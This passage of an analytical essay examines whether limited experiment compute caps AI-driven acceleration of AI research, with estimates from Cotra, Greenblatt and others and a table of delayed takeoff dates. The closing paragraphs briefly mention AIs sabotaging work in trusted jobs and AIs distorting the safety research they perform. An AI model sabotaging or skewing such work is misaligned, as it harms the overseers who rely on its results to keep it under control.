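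If experiments limit research, doubling the pace of overall progress requires a much larger gain in labour. Cotra (2026) estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that algorithms would have to improve about two to three times as fast, because they are only one source of progress alongside larger training runs. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, the required increase in labour is the square of that, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Because ideas also get harder to find, she puts the figure today at perhaps 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12. Cotra's figure refers to every researcher working ten times as fast, which is worth more than having ten times as many researchers, because a larger group would have to coordinate and might duplicate work.

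Other estimates of the labour gain needed for a doubling differ widely. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Greenblatt guesses about 5 times and puts the figure implied by the AI Futures Project's model at around 8 times. Anthropic had earlier suggested that a doubling would take roughly ten times the gain it was then seeing, which Greenblatt interprets as about 40 times. A higher figure implies that research is more constrained by something other than labour.

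All of these figures assume that AI labour grows while research compute stays on its previous trend. But *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to give them more chips. It uses Greenblatt's rule that software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. Under this rule, making algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast takes 5.3 times as much labour if only labour increases, but 2.5 times as much of each if labour and compute grow together. In the second case, labour accounts for 55% of the gain, so AI's share of Anthropic's acceleration falls from METR's figure of 80% to about 44%.

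The argument is sound if Anthropic's research compute grew faster than before, since the old pace already included growth at the old rate. According to You, Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, which suggests consistently fast growth rather than a sudden jump. Growth in research compute could still have sped up within that total, but the spending figures alone do not show this.

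Anthropic cannot free many more chips for research by turning customers away. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that serving customers accounted for less than a third of the company's $8.9 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026. Moving all of that compute to research would increase research compute by at most half. A larger increase would require new chips, though the company could also move chips from training runs to experiments.

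Running AI researchers may already take more compute than AI 2027 assumed. AI-driven research used about 12% of Anthropic's research and development compute in one week of July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). The comparable figure in Dean's split for 2026 is about 6%. But if the 12% includes the experiments that the AIs launched, running the AIs themselves took less than 12%.

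### What a binding limit would do to the dates

Dean's multipliers of 4, 10 and 50, each applied for a quarter of a year, add up to 16 years of research at the human pace by October 2027, when AI 2027's superintelligent phase begins. The table gives estimates of when the same research would be complete if a shortage of experiment compute capped the multiplier.

| Highest multiplier that experiment compute allows | 16 years of research complete by |
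|---|---|
| No cap | October 2027 |
| 10 | October 2028 |
| 4 | January 2031 |
| 2 | January 2035 |

A cap of 10 would delay superintelligence by only a year, whereas a cap of 2 would turn a sudden takeoff into most of a decade of fast progress. All the dates would also be later if automated research starts after early 2027, as Kokotajlo now expects. The longer delays are probably overestimates, because the calculation leaves out progress from larger training runs and assumes that the cap never rises. The supply of chips is growing quickly, and new chips would allow more experiments.

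A binding limit on computing power would therefore make the pace of AI research depend more on the supply of chips. A pause in building data centres or a collapse in investment would slow research much more than if AI researchers could easily manage without new experiments. Tadepalli concludes that his result favours regulations restricting research compute. Such rules would have less effect if small experiments were enough, and a developer would probably discover this before a regulator did.

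This limit on research would not make existing AIs more expensive to run. If additional AI researchers achieved little because they couldn't run enough experiments, a company could put the same copies to work for customers instead. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AIs no smarter than people become numerous through ordinary business, does not require research to speed up. Neither does sabotage by AIs in trusted jobs or a gradual loss of human influence.

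The extra time might help safety research more than research that makes models more capable. IT之家 reports that Anthropic believes safety research usually needs much less compute than training frontier models. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments would slow safety research less, and AI labour could speed it up while a lack of chips delayed other research. But if AIs do much of the safety research, people need to be able to trust the results, and a chip shortage would not reduce the danger Hubinger described, that AIs would distort them.
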